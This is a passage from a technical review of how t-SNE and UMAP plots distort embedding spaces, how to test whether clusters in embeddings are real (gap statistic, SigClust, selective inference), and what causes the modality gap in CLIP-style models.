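
$$J = 1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. For t-SNE and UMAP, the average was consistently above 0.7. Two sets of 30 that share 14 members have a distance of about 0.7, so more than half of the dots around a typical dot were not its neighbours in the data. The initial PCA accounts for some of the loss. But even when the plots were compared with the PCA output that t-SNE and UMAP received, the average was above 0.8, which corresponds to fewer than ten shared neighbours out of 30.

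Biologists also use the plots to judge whether two batches of cells are alike. Chari and Pachter took cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb and computed, for each cell, the share of its neighbours that came from the same condition. The plot separated the two conditions when they were well mixed, and after the data were prepared another way, it blended some groups of cells that were completely unmixed. They also found that two methods for merging pancreas datasets mixed the cells about equally well, yet only one of the UMAP plots looked well mixed. Anyone who plots two kinds of input together to show that a training method has brought them closer can be misled in the same way, and the remedy is to compute the share of same-source neighbours in the embedding space.

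Chari and Pachter built Picasso, a neural network that arranges cells into any outline the user chooses while preserving the distances between cells as well as it can. The demonstration that drew the most attention arranged cells in the shape of an elephant. They scored the result with two measures that rely on cell-type labels. The inter-type correlation compares the distances between types in the plot with those in the data, and the intra-type correlation compares the spread within each type. On three datasets, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and it did better on spread within types. Chari and Pachter concluded that the shapes in such plots are arbitrary and that the plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

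Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reran the comparison and got the same scores, but objected to the two measures used. Both are based on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve, and PCA scored best on them. The t-SNE and UMAP plots visibly separated the cell types, while PCA and the elephant piled them on top of one another, but neither measure reflected this. Lause and colleagues therefore added four measures that could reflect the separation, the first two using the ten nearest neighbours.

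| Measure | What it compares | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour accuracy | How often a dot's nearest dots have the same cell type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Neighbour recall | How many of a cell's nearest neighbours in the data are also its nearest in the plot | 15% to 40% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score | How compact and separate the cell types are in the plot | Higher by more than 0.3 | Lower |
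| Adjusted mutual information | How well clusters found in the plot match the cell types | Higher by more than 0.25 | Lower |

### Why both sets of numbers can be true

The two papers largely agree on how well the plots preserve neighbours. When both neighbour sets have the same size, a recall of r corresponds to a Jaccard distance of 1 - r/(2 - r), so recalls of 40% and 15% correspond to distances of 0.75 and 0.92. The figures in the reply indicate no better preservation than the original ones, although the comparison is rough because one paper counts 10 neighbours and the other 30.

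A projection can have high accuracy and low recall because a cell type usually has far more than ten members. Randomly shuffling the positions of 1,001 cells within an island of one type still leaves every dot with ten neighbours of the right type, so accuracy stays at 100%, but recall drops to about 1%. The elephant, by contrast, can keep the centres of the cell types in roughly the right positions relative to each other while letting the types overlap, which gives a decent distance score but poor accuracy.

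The shuffled island is also a useful baseline for recall. Randomly shuffling the cells in an island of 67 still gives a recall of 15%, whereas ten dots picked at random from a whole plot of 5,000 would include only about 0.2% of a given cell's true neighbours on average. If the clusters are that small, a recall of 15% shows that cells landed on the right island but is no evidence that the arrangement inside it was preserved.

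In the reply by Lause and colleagues, the cell types had a much higher silhouette score in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the gene data, and neighbour accuracy was similar or higher. They take this to mean that distances between thousands of gene measurements are too noisy to be worth preserving. Work by Bergam and colleagues suggests that the higher score could also reflect plots exaggerating the gaps between cell types, and both explanations can be right. Either way, a silhouette score computed on the plotted points is not evidence of separation in the embedding space, so researchers should compute it on the vectors.

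The two papers' numbers do conflict on one point. Chari and Pachter predicted the labels of 30% of the cells from their 50 nearest neighbours, and the predictions were consistently worse in two dimensions than in more. They used more neighbours than Lause and colleagues, and partly different data. Lause and colleagues limited their reply to the elephant, so they do not discuss the discrepancy.

#### Labels that came from clustering

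Every measure in the dispute except recall and the Jaccard distance depends on labels, and most of the cell-type labels came from clustering the same gene data. Chari and Pachter point out that two common software packages, Scanpy and Seurat, use the same neighbour graph for clustering and plotting. Cells connected in that graph tend to get the same label and to be plotted close together. An accuracy above 90% may therefore be partly due to the shared graph.

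Lause and colleagues acknowledged the problem and tested for it by simulating gene counts for cells whose true class they knew, basing the simulation on one of the real datasets. PCA again scored best on the distance measures, but only t-SNE and UMAP separated the true classes. This answers the objection that the labels produced the result. Because the simulation had classes built in, it doesn't show how the plots behave on data without classes.

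Labels from an independent source avoid this problem. One of Chari and Pachter's datasets had such labels, from DNA barcodes that recorded each cell's drug treatment. These labels were also harder to predict from the plot than from the higher-dimensional data.

Lause and colleagues make the stronger argument about the elephant. A picture that mixes up the cell types is less faithful than one that keeps them apart, and measures that rate the two alike miss something people care about. Chari and Pachter are right about individual neighbours and distances. However, all these percentages come from gene data, and projections may preserve the vectors of an image or text model better or worse.

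### Which readings suit which plots

Jeon and colleagues examined what people try to read from projections in 136 papers published since 2008 on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 papers and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues sorted the uses into seven tasks and drew on earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods suit each one. The alternatives to t-SNE and UMAP were PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve the distance between every pair of points.

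| Task | Example with photographs | Methods rated suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Find a point's neighbours | Which photographs resemble this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Find outliers | Which photographs fit no group? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Find clusters | Which groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Compare distances between points | Is this soup more like a stew or a pie? | PCA, MDS |
| Judge the separation of labelled classes | How far apart are soups and pies? | PCA, MDS |
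| Compare distances between clusters | Are soups closer to stews than to pies? | PCA, MDS |
| Compare the density of clusters | Are soups more varied than pies? | PCA, MDS |

Most papers used suitable methods for the first three tasks. A much smaller share did so for the other four, largely because researchers used t-SNE and UMAP for those too.

These ratings are relative. On the single-cell data, t-SNE and UMAP kept at least three times as many neighbours as PCA, so they are better for finding neighbours, but most of the neighbours in the plot were still wrong. Switching to PCA to compare distances is little help if the plot leaves out most of the variance. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers, and the first two principal components held less than 7% of the variance. PCA and MDS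 both produced a fuzzy cloud, while t-SNE and UMAP produced islands for topics such as video games and mathematics.

Jeon and colleagues themselves qualify the entry on labelled classes. They note that t-SNE and UMAP can show fairly well whether classes are mixed, but exaggerate the distance between classes that are not. This most affects points that belong to two groups. De Bodt and colleagues note that in plots of human genomes, a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. A photograph that shows both a soup and a pie could likewise appear inside the soup cluster or the pie cluster.

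The entry on outliers is harder to defend, at least for t-SNE. Jeon and colleagues base it on how these methods separate neighbours from non-neighbours, and on a user study in which people found outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. But a theorem by Bergam and colleagues limits how far away t-SNE can place even the most extreme outlier. The conflict may come partly from different meanings of "outlier". In the papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed, it often meant a point that might not belong to its group, such as a pie among the soups, and a t-SNE plot can reveal those. Measuring distances in the embedding space is a safer way to find inputs that resemble nothing else in the dataset.

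#### Why the misuse persists

Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern of misuse when they excluded papers published before two of the best-known guides (2016 and 2019) to reading t-SNE and UMAP plots. To find out why the misuse persisted, they interviewed 12 researchers who use projections and eight who study them.

Eight of the 12 users had adjusted settings by hand until the plot was easy to interpret or looked pleasing, with well-separated groups. Four did this without understanding what the settings do. Three said they chose UMAP because reviewers might criticize a less familiar method. One had used it on an advisor's recommendation without checking anything, and two had asked a chatbot which method to use. The specialists said that t-SNE and UMAP have good software, which is hard to find for the alternatives, and two suspected that people simply like pictures with clear clusters.

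The twelve interviews show how a published plot can be the tidiest of many, though they can't establish how common this is. Few of the papers in the review reported their settings, so readers usually can't tell whether a plot was selected this way.

### Repeated runs and stable noise

One check is to redraw the plot with a new random seed. t-SNE and UMAP both involve chance, and a structure that vanishes when the seed changes deserves little trust. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP with default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. They aligned the plots by shifting, rotating and scaling them, then measured the remaining differences. The plots were nearly the same every time for some datasets but varied a great deal for others. For one dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible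 clusters changed between runs.

Nylund and colleagues' more important finding came from points drawn from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, a round cloud with no clusters. UMAP plotted these points with denser and sparser patches, which barely changed over 1,000 runs. Someone who knew that UMAP plots can vary and repeated the run as a check would have become more confident in a pattern that came from noise.

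When UMAP is rerun on the same data with a new seed, the neighbour graph and usually the starting layout stay the same, so the seed mainly changes the random steps used to adjust the layout. Any accidental crowding in the sample is already in the graph, so it reappears in every run. Agreement between seeds therefore rules out a layout that went wrong by chance, but it doesn't rule out sampling noise.

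Nylund and colleagues changed the data slightly before each run, either by adding random noise to the vectors or by leaving some points out. They then aligned the resulting plots and placed each dot at its median position. Adding 1% or 5% noise weakened the false patches without much effect on standard quality scores. Adding more noise or leaving points out damaged local neighbourhoods but often improved the overall layout. They also drew an ellipse around each dot to show how far it moved between runs. They have not yet tested whether readers draw better conclusions from these plots. For a model that embeds photographs, a fresh sample of photographs would be a stricter test, because accidents in the first sample are unlikely to recur in the second.

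A check should vary the projection's settings as well as its seed. Chari and Pachter ran UMAP on points from a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, a standard test shape without clusters. Depending on the number of neighbours, the plot could split the sheet into separate groups of points.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) use UMAP more carefully in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They studied a small language model with 16 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. For each of 260,000 tokens in context, they computed 16 numbers, one per head, measuring how strongly the head supports or opposes the prediction of that token. The UMAP plot of these numbers resembled a long snake with a fin, and the fin consisted of spaces and line breaks.

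Wang and colleagues redrew the plot with neighbour counts from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any structure that did not appear in every version. They also trained three more models from different random starts. All three had a fin, although in two it developed differently during training. A plot of the first three principal components did not show the fin. They say this is because the relevant variation lies in later components.

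Wang and colleagues also went back to the 16 numbers and found that they change as more spaces precede a token. This is the strongest evidence for the fin because, unlike the explanation above, it doesn't depend on UMAP.

### Measuring the distortion

Neighbour recall measures how well a plot matches the embedding space, which repeating the plot does not. It is easy to compute from the vectors and the positions of the dots. De Bodt and colleagues advise researchers to report it, or a similar measure, whenever their argument relies heavily on a plot. They also concede that such scores are better for comparing plots than for judging one. Researchers usually don't know the best score that any flat plot of the data could reach, so they often can't tell whether a plot is good enough. Comparing the score with one computed after shuffling the dots inside each cluster, as in the island of 1,001 cells,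 at least provides a low baseline.

#### Precision and recall of classes

When classes people expected fail to appear as clusters, the fault may lie in the vectors, in the settings or in the drawing. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate these causes by examining the neighbour graph before the algorithm draws anything. Let N be the set of points connected to point i in the graph, S the members of N that share its class, and w the weight of each connection. The precision of point i is

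$$P_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in S}w_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in N}w_{ij}}$$

A low value means that i will be pulled towards other classes. The matching measure of recall is

$$R_i=\frac{|S|}{|S|+m_i}$$

where m counts the members of the class that i misses. In the strict version, i misses every member to which it has no direct connection. In the lenient version, it misses only those it cannot reach through a chain of points from its own class. (This recall concerns classes, whereas neighbour recall concerns individual neighbours and needs no labels.)

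Van der Hoorn and colleagues tried the measures on three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into fragments. The lenient recall reached 1 at a perplexity of 5, and the strict recall reached 1 at 68. Beyond that, connections appeared between clusters, and precision had fallen to 0.37 at a perplexity of 149. A poor setting can thus hide even clusters that are obvious in the data, and researchers can use these measures to detect the problem before drawing a plot.

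They also applied the measures to 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain, labelled by the bundle they belong to. In one UMAP plot, a bundle appeared in two pieces with another bundle between them. In a second run with the same settings, it appeared in one piece. The bundle's lenient recall was very high, which means the graph connected its members and the split came from the layout. The second plot had a better silhouette score, but that score could not have shown that the layout caused the split.

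Some people use the method to choose settings. Van der Hoorn and colleagues searched for the perplexity with the best combination of precision and recall, and for the fibres they arrived at 606, whereas common software uses 30. Such a search finds the setting at which the given labels look most like clusters, so the resulting plot illustrates the labels well but is no longer independent evidence that the vectors separate them.

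#### Distortion at each point

A single score for a whole plot can hide that one region is accurate and another badly stretched. Mapmakers have long shown distortion region by region, by printing small circles across a world map and letting the projection deform them. Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026), in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, do something similar for t-SNE and UMAP. Their software estimates how the plot stretches or squeezes distances around each point and draws an ellipse there. A large ellipse means the plot has spread the points out, and a long, thin one means it has stretched one direction more than the other.

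In their first test, Sankaran and colleagues drew 500 points from each of two Gaussian groups, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other. UMAP drew the two groups at about the same size and density, but the ellipses showed the lost difference by being small in the wide group and large in the narrow one. In a set of 2,683 blood cells, the ellipses suggested that UMAP had merged two kinds of monocyte, a white blood cell. The software also flags neighbourhoods whose points are close together in the data but separated in the plot.

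The ellipses are estimates that depend on a choice of scale and neighbour count, and on the assumption that the data lie near a smooth surface with few dimensions. In both examples, Sankaran and colleagues also capped extreme values to keep a few points from dominating the picture. But for a claim that one concept is more varied than another, even a rough estimate is better evidence than the size of an island in the plot. Chari and Pachter found over 2.5 million small groups of equidistant cells in one mouse dataset. The cells were tightly packed in some groups and far apart in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way.

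### Plots as a source of hypotheses

Even a plot that passes these checks doesn't test a hypothesis. In their review, De Bodt and colleagues value plots as a source of hypotheses but reject using a two-dimensional plot to support a definitive claim about the data. They advise researchers to run clustering, classification and similar analyses on the higher-dimensional vectors, and to report which methods and settings they tried before choosing the published plot.

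In the Wikipedia example, De Bodt and colleagues found the coloured clusters by running HDBSCAN on the UMAP plot itself, and a language model named them. They state in the caption that the clusters only annotate what is visible in the plot and that nobody should use them for further analysis. This warning applies to taking the topic names as proof that the language model organises text by topic.

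Supporters of the plots wrote much of this guidance, so their refusal to treat the plots as proof is more telling. Kobak co-wrote both the review and the reply to Chari and Pachter, and McInnes, who introduced UMAP, contributed to the review. The two camps agree on this point, since Lause and colleagues also want researchers to validate any insight in the original data.

Chari and Pachter still disagree with Lause and colleagues about whether the plots are worth exploring at all. Chari and Pachter argue that a user has to explore the data and the quirks of the method at the same time, and often needs to know the answer already to tell them apart. They would replace the all-purpose plot with a calculation or picture designed for each question. Lause and colleagues reply that a picture can prompt questions nobody had thought to ask, such as whether two groups are separable or whether a batch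 of data has gone wrong. This seems right as long as someone runs the follow-up test, because a false lead then wastes only the time it takes to check.

Researchers often don't check their projections. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* covers 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. In many of them, researchers used the plot as an informal statistical test, treating visible separation as confirmation that their measurements could tell known groups apart. In one physics paper, researchers took separate clusters in a PCA plot as confirmation that an electronic sensor could identify the flower a honey came from. Others first checked that known groups looked separate, then trusted the same plot to reveal new relationships. A plot that places the known groups correctly may still misrepresent other relationships in the data.

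A test of an idea suggested by a picture has to use something other than that picture. For a claim that photographs of soup form a cluster, a significance test can check whether the original vectors are more clustered than data without any groups would be.

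## Testing for clusters in the embedding space itself

Running a clustering algorithm on the points of a t-SNE or UMAP plot is a circular way to confirm the clusters seen in it. The algorithm uses the same coordinates as the picture, so it may only find gaps that the projection created.

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, show how much this can matter. They studied a network that turns noisy radio signals into bits. It is not multimodal, but they looked for learned concepts in the same way. They recorded the network's activity on 40,000 signals and ran HDBSCAN on summaries of that activity, with and without applying UMAP first. The results at the last layer they examined were as follows.

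| | With UMAP first | Without UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Signals assigned to a cluster | About 24,000 | About 19,000 |
| Number of clusters | 1,176 | 139 |
| Mean persistence (HDBSCAN's measure of a cluster's stability) | 0.033 | 0.0015 |
| Physical meaning | None clear | Clearer, with clusters among the noisiest and the cleanest signals |

UMAP raised the stability score about twentyfold but made the clusters harder to interpret. It reduced the data to five dimensions, so the problem isn't limited to two-dimensional plots. When Tuononen and colleagues skipped their usual summarising step and used the raw activity, HDBSCAN found 473 clusters with UMAP and none without it.

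Even the 139 clusters are weak evidence of separate groups. At an earlier layer, HDBSCAN without UMAP found eight clusters, but one of them held all but 52 of the 33,115 clustered signals. Tuononen and colleagues concluded that the network had no distinct concepts of this kind, only a continuum from noisy to clean signals. They saw that continuum in two-dimensional UMAP plots, so UMAP was useful for visualization even though it was misleading as a step before clustering.

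### Why clustering nearly always finds groups

The k-means algorithm, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, returns k groups whatever the data look like. Algorithms that don't need the number of groups specified in advance can also divide a single group. In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) ran one such algorithm, Leiden, on brain cells that biologists had labelled as a single subclass. It split 60 such cells into two clusters and 180 into three.

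HDBSCAN is more conservative because it can leave points unassigned. Tuononen and colleagues ran it on photographs passed through ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, using the settings an earlier paper recommended, and found that it left 73% to 95% of them unassigned. But the number of clusters still depends on the minimum cluster size. Raising that from 5 to 19 reduced the radio network's clusters from 139 to 15.

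No algorithm can remove this need for choices. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can satisfy three conditions that each sound reasonable:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- **Richness:** for every possible way of dividing the points into groups, some set of distances produces that division.
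- **Consistency:** shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between them leaves the clusters unchanged.

To prove this, suppose a method satisfies all three properties. By richness, some set of distances A puts every point in its own cluster, and another set B puts all the points in one cluster. Multiplying every distance in B by a large enough constant makes each one larger than the matching distance in A, and by scale invariance the points still form one cluster. But going from A to the enlarged B only stretches distances between clusters, so by consistency every point should still be in its own cluster, which is a contradiction.

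Researchers get around the theorem by dropping one of its conditions. They drop richness when they fix the number of clusters in advance, and scale invariance when they merge points that are closer than a fixed distance. The theorem supports the argument of de Bodt and colleagues that clustering involves subjective choices too. A claim about "the clusters" in an embedding space therefore needs a stated criterion, though the theorem doesn't show that clusters are unreal.

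### Testing groups on the data that formed them

Once an algorithm has returned two clusters, it is tempting to test whether their means differ. A simple example shows why this fails. Draw 100 numbers from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cut them at zero. The two halves have means near -0.8 and +0.8, and the standard deviation within each is about 0.6. With 50 numbers in each half, the t-statistic is

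$$t=\frac{0.8-(-0.8)}{0.6\sqrt{1/50+1/50}}\approx 13$$

which corresponds to a p-value of around 10⁻²³, although there is only one group. A t-test assumes that someone fixed the groups before seeing the numbers, whereas this cut guarantees that every number in one half is larger than every number in the other. Collecting more data makes the error worse. With 400 draws, t is about 26.

Statisticians call this double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured its effect by clustering simulated data and computing ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. Only 37% of the intervals contained the true difference when there was no real signal, compared with 86% for a medium signal and 91% for a strong one. Double dipping therefore does the most harm when it is unclear whether the groups exist.

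### Comparing with data that have no groups

One remedy is to run the same clustering on artificial data without groups and check whether the real data look more clustered. The result depends on the choice of artificial data.

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, compares the data with points spread uniformly over a box of the same size. Let W_k be the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster when there are k clusters. This sum falls as k grows, even without real groups, so the researcher computes how far it lies below its usual value for uniform data:

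$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\mathrm{E}[\log W_k^{*}]-\log W_k$$

The star marks the uniform data, and E is the average over many artificial data sets. The usual rule is to choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for simulation error. The gap statistic can indicate a single cluster, whereas the silhouette score needs at least two clusters.

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, has a different null hypothesis, that all the points come from one Gaussian distribution, which may be wider in some directions than in others. The researcher splits the data in two with k-means and computes W₂/W₁, the share of the spread that remains within the two groups. They then simulate many Gaussian datasets with the same estimated variances and split each one the same way. The p-value is the proportion of simulated datasets whose share is at least as low as that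 of the real data. Those variances are difficult to estimate when there are few vectors and each has hundreds of dimensions.

Both tests handle the 100 normal draws correctly, but they can disagree about other shapes. For three shapes without gaps, the table gives the share of the spread that remains after the best split in two. A share clearly below the reference value counts as evidence of groups.

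| Data | Share remaining | Uniform reference (gap statistic) | Gaussian reference (SigClust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution in one dimension | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Points spread evenly along a line | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Points spread evenly around a ring | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

With 100 points on the line, SigClust would usually reject its null hypothesis. That would be correct, since the points aren't Gaussian, but it wouldn't prove that they form two groups. With enough points, both tests also reject for the ring. For the gap statistic, the difference between the ring and the uniform square grows with the number of clusters. With four clusters, the share of variance left within them is 0.19 for the ring and 0.25 for the square. An embedding that traces a smooth curve could therefore be mistaken for a set of clusters.

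A researcher can make the comparison more realistic by generating synthetic null data that match the embedding in every respect except the groups. Shuffling each coordinate separately across the inputs is easy and keeps each coordinate's distribution, but it destroys the correlations between coordinates, so a single elongated cloud may look clustered by comparison. A better generator preserves the correlations too. The null hypothesis is that the embedding came from the generator, so rejecting it can also mean that the generator left out some ordinary feature of the data other than clusters.

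Synthetic data are useful because they can go through the whole analysis, including UMAP. If synthetic datasets that imitate the radio data but contain no groups also produced about 1,000 clusters after UMAP and HDBSCAN, the count of 1,176 would be little evidence of real groups. The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of synthetic datasets. With 99, it is 0.01.

### Correcting for the choice of clusters

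Selective inference keeps the real data and changes the reference distribution. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) test the null hypothesis that two clusters have the same true mean. They calculate how often, under that hypothesis, the cluster means would be at least as far apart as observed, counting only datasets in which the algorithm returns the same two clusters.

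To compute this, they slide the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their centres and find the distances at which the algorithm still returns them. In one of their examples the centres were 4 units apart, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. If d is the observed distance and S is the set of distances that give the same clusters, the p-value is

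$$p=P(\phi\geq d\mid \phi\in S)$$

where φ follows the distribution that the distance would have if the groups had been fixed in advance and had equal means.

In the example with 100 draws, the means of the halves are 1.6 apart. The draw closest to zero is typically only about 0.0125 away from it, so the halves can move together by just 0.025 before a point crosses the cut. S therefore starts at about 1.575. The difference between two means of 50 draws has a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives

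$$p=\frac{P(\phi\geq 1.6)}{P(\phi\geq 1.575)}\approx 0.37$$

The p-value has risen from 10⁻²³ to 0.37, which is not statistically significant. If the numbers had come from two groups centred at -3 and +3, there would be a wide gap around zero. The halves could then move much closer together without changing the clusters, so p would be practically zero.

The original test assumes Gaussian data with a known variance, equal in every direction. Overestimating the variance keeps the test valid but makes real groups harder to detect. Later work relaxes some of these limits. Chen and Witten adapted the approach to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022), and *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) extends testing after clustering to counts with many zeros, which are common in gene data. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds a little randomness to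 the clustering and obtains a valid p-value each time two clusters merge. In its simulations, the method outperformed ordinary hierarchical clustering with the gap statistic.

### When splitting the data helps

Holding out half the data does not solve the problem if the researcher sorts the held-out points into the clusters and then compares their means. Suppose clustering 50 of the 100 draws gives a cut at zero. Splitting the other 50 at zero still gives a t-statistic of about 9, because the split uses the same values that the test compares. Gao and colleagues found the same problem in simulations where they clustered one half and assigned each point in the other half to a cluster by its three nearest neighbours.

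Clusters can reappear in the second half of the data without being separate groups. For example, when k-means looks for two clusters in one dimension, it splits almost any large sample from a normal distribution near the middle, so it finds nearly the same two clusters in each half of the data.

A split does work if researchers use the first half only to choose which direction to test. For example, a researcher can cluster half of the photographs, draw a line through two of the centres, and project the other half onto that line. Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test (1985) then tests the null hypothesis that the projected points have a single peak. The test is valid because the held-out photographs played no part in choosing the line. But it uses only half the data and can miss groups that overlap along the line. It would also reject the null hypothesis for an evenly filled ring, because the ring's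 projection piles up at both ends.

Data thinning splits each vector instead of dividing up the inputs. For a Gaussian vector x, the researcher draws random noise e with mean zero and the same covariance, and computes x + e and x - e. The two results are independent, so the researcher can cluster one version and compare the means in the other. This requires knowing the covariance, which is difficult. In Chen and Gao's simulations, thinning with an estimated covariance was valid but conservative, rejecting about 2% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level.

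### Tests on neural network embeddings

Most of these methods come from work on genes and cells, and their published demonstrations use that kind of data, but Chen and Gao also tried theirs on text embeddings. Their version of selective inference doesn't require a known covariance. It holds the sample covariance of the two clusters being compared fixed, generates rearrangements of their points, and keeps those for which the clustering algorithm returns the same clusters. The null hypothesis is that all points in the two clusters have the same true mean, which is slightly stricter than the null in the original test.

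The experiment used patients' reviews of drugs. A small language model, bge-small-en-v1.5, turned each review into 384 numbers, which PCA reduced to 20. The principal components came from other reviews, so the reviews in the test did not influence this step. One dataset had 100 reviews each of drugs for birth control, depression and acne. K-means with three clusters recovered these groups almost perfectly, and the selective test gave p-values between 0.0005 and 0.005 for the three pairs of clusters.

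The other dataset had 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs. k-means split the reviews into groups of 41 and 34. An ordinary test gave a p-value of 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the selective test gave 0.14. Someone who plotted the groups and ran only the ordinary test could easily have named them as distinct concepts, despite the weak evidence that they differ.

The result of 0.14 does not prove that the negative reviews are a single group. They might well divide by side effect, for instance, and 75 reviews may be too few to show it. An older selective test with an estimated covariance found no significant difference even between the birth control, depression and acne reviews, with p-values from 0.15 to 0.97. Failing to reject is therefore informative only if the test could have detected groups of the expected size.

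Applying the test to CLIP-like embeddings raises further problems. The two clusters together must contain at least two more points than the vectors have dimensions, so 512-dimensional vectors need at least 514 points or must first be reduced with PCA. Vectors scaled to length 1 also can't be exactly Gaussian, because they lie on a sphere. Chen and Gao's test tolerated some departures from the Gaussian assumption after k-means, but after hierarchical clustering it rejected the null hypothesis too often when the data had heavy tails.

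The number of comparisons also matters. The radio network's 139 clusters form 9,591 pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 480 false positives if no pair really differed. Choosing to test the two clusters that look furthest apart introduces another selection effect, which Chen and Gao's test doesn't currently correct for.

Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, include the neural network itself in the correction. They cluster the network's embeddings with k-means, then test whether a chosen feature of the original inputs differs between two clusters. Their theory requires Gaussian inputs with a known covariance and a network trained on other data. They apply the test to gene activity, where each feature is a gene that biologists may care about. For photographs, the equivalent test would compare the average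 value of one pixel, which would provide little information about a concept.

None of these demonstrations uses a multimodal model, but the drug reviews show that the tests can work on neural embeddings and can overturn a conclusion that an ordinary test would support.

Passing such a test is evidence that the sample contains groups under the chosen distance, provided that the test's assumptions hold and that other shapes, such as a ring, can't explain the result. A different distance may give different groups. When Tuononen and colleagues summarised the same layer by its average activity and used Euclidean distance, HDBSCAN found 296 clusters instead of 139. The test also doesn't identify what the members of a group have in common, so forty near-identical copies of one photograph could easily pass.

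## Clusters that follow one modality

Two clusters can also pass a significance test when they differ only in modality. In a dual encoder such as CLIP, the clearest clusters in a joint plot are usually the images and the texts. In a fusion model, inputs may cluster by their text alone, whatever their images show.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to describe the modality gap (they are a different team from the one behind the chest X-ray study). They ran 5,000 captioned photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection, through CLIP and subtracted the mean text vector from the mean image vector:

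$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

where x_i and y_i are the image and text vectors of pair i. The length of Δ is the usual measure of the gap. For CLIP it was 0.82, which is large for vectors of length 1, since two such vectors at right angles are only 1.41 apart. In UMAP plots, CLIP's images and texts formed two separate islands. So did the two modalities in models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

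### How the gap arises

According to Liang, Zhang and colleagues, the gap exists before training starts. A network's vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone, so any two point in broadly similar directions. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions have an average cosine similarity of about 0. For the MSCOCO pairs, the average was 0.47 among CLIP's image vectors and 0.51 among its text vectors. In an image network with random weights, the average was 0.99, and cones appeared even when the inputs were random noise.

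The cone depends heavily on the non-linear step between layers. ReLU, a common choice for this step, replaces every negative number with zero, so a layer's outputs can't point in opposite directions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues proved that passing two vectors through a random layer with ReLU very probably makes them more similar, unless they are already nearly aligned. The random weights also determine where the cone points. When the researchers initialised one network 25 times and gave each version the same data, the outputs formed 25 separate clusters in a UMAP plot.

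A dual encoder has separate networks for images and text, so their vectors start out in different cones. An untrained model can therefore produce the same separate image and text clusters in a plot as a trained one. On this account, training then preserves the gap between them. When Liang, Zhang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, the contrastive loss (the matching penalty that CLIP minimises) went up.

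Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, argue that the loss creates the gap and doesn't just preserve it. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and shifted its initial vectors to overlap with those of the first. They then paired each of 2,048 photographs with itself and trained until the loss reached zero. The setup had only one modality, no mismatched pairs and no initial gap. A linear classifier identified which encoder a vector came from no better than chance before training, but with 100% accuracy afterward.

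The distance between the two means had risen only from 0.00 to 0.06, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that the modalities mix. Two sets can be close on average and still separate completely if the vectors vary even less in the direction that divides them. Subtracting each modality's mean also makes the distance exactly zero, even for vectors from two unrelated networks. The classifier's accuracy is a useful second measure, with 50% meaning that it can't separate the modalities.

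Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, support the view that the loss creates the gap, and they trace it to the temperature, the constant τ in the loss. They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on handwritten digits at 14 temperatures. At τ = 0.01, the value CLIP reaches in training, the means of the two encoders' embeddings ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier separated the embeddings perfectly. UMAP plots showed the two sets of embeddings overlapping at the start and splitting immediately afterwards. From about τ = 0.09 upwards, the distance between the means stayed near 0.07, and at high temperatures the classifier did no better than chance.

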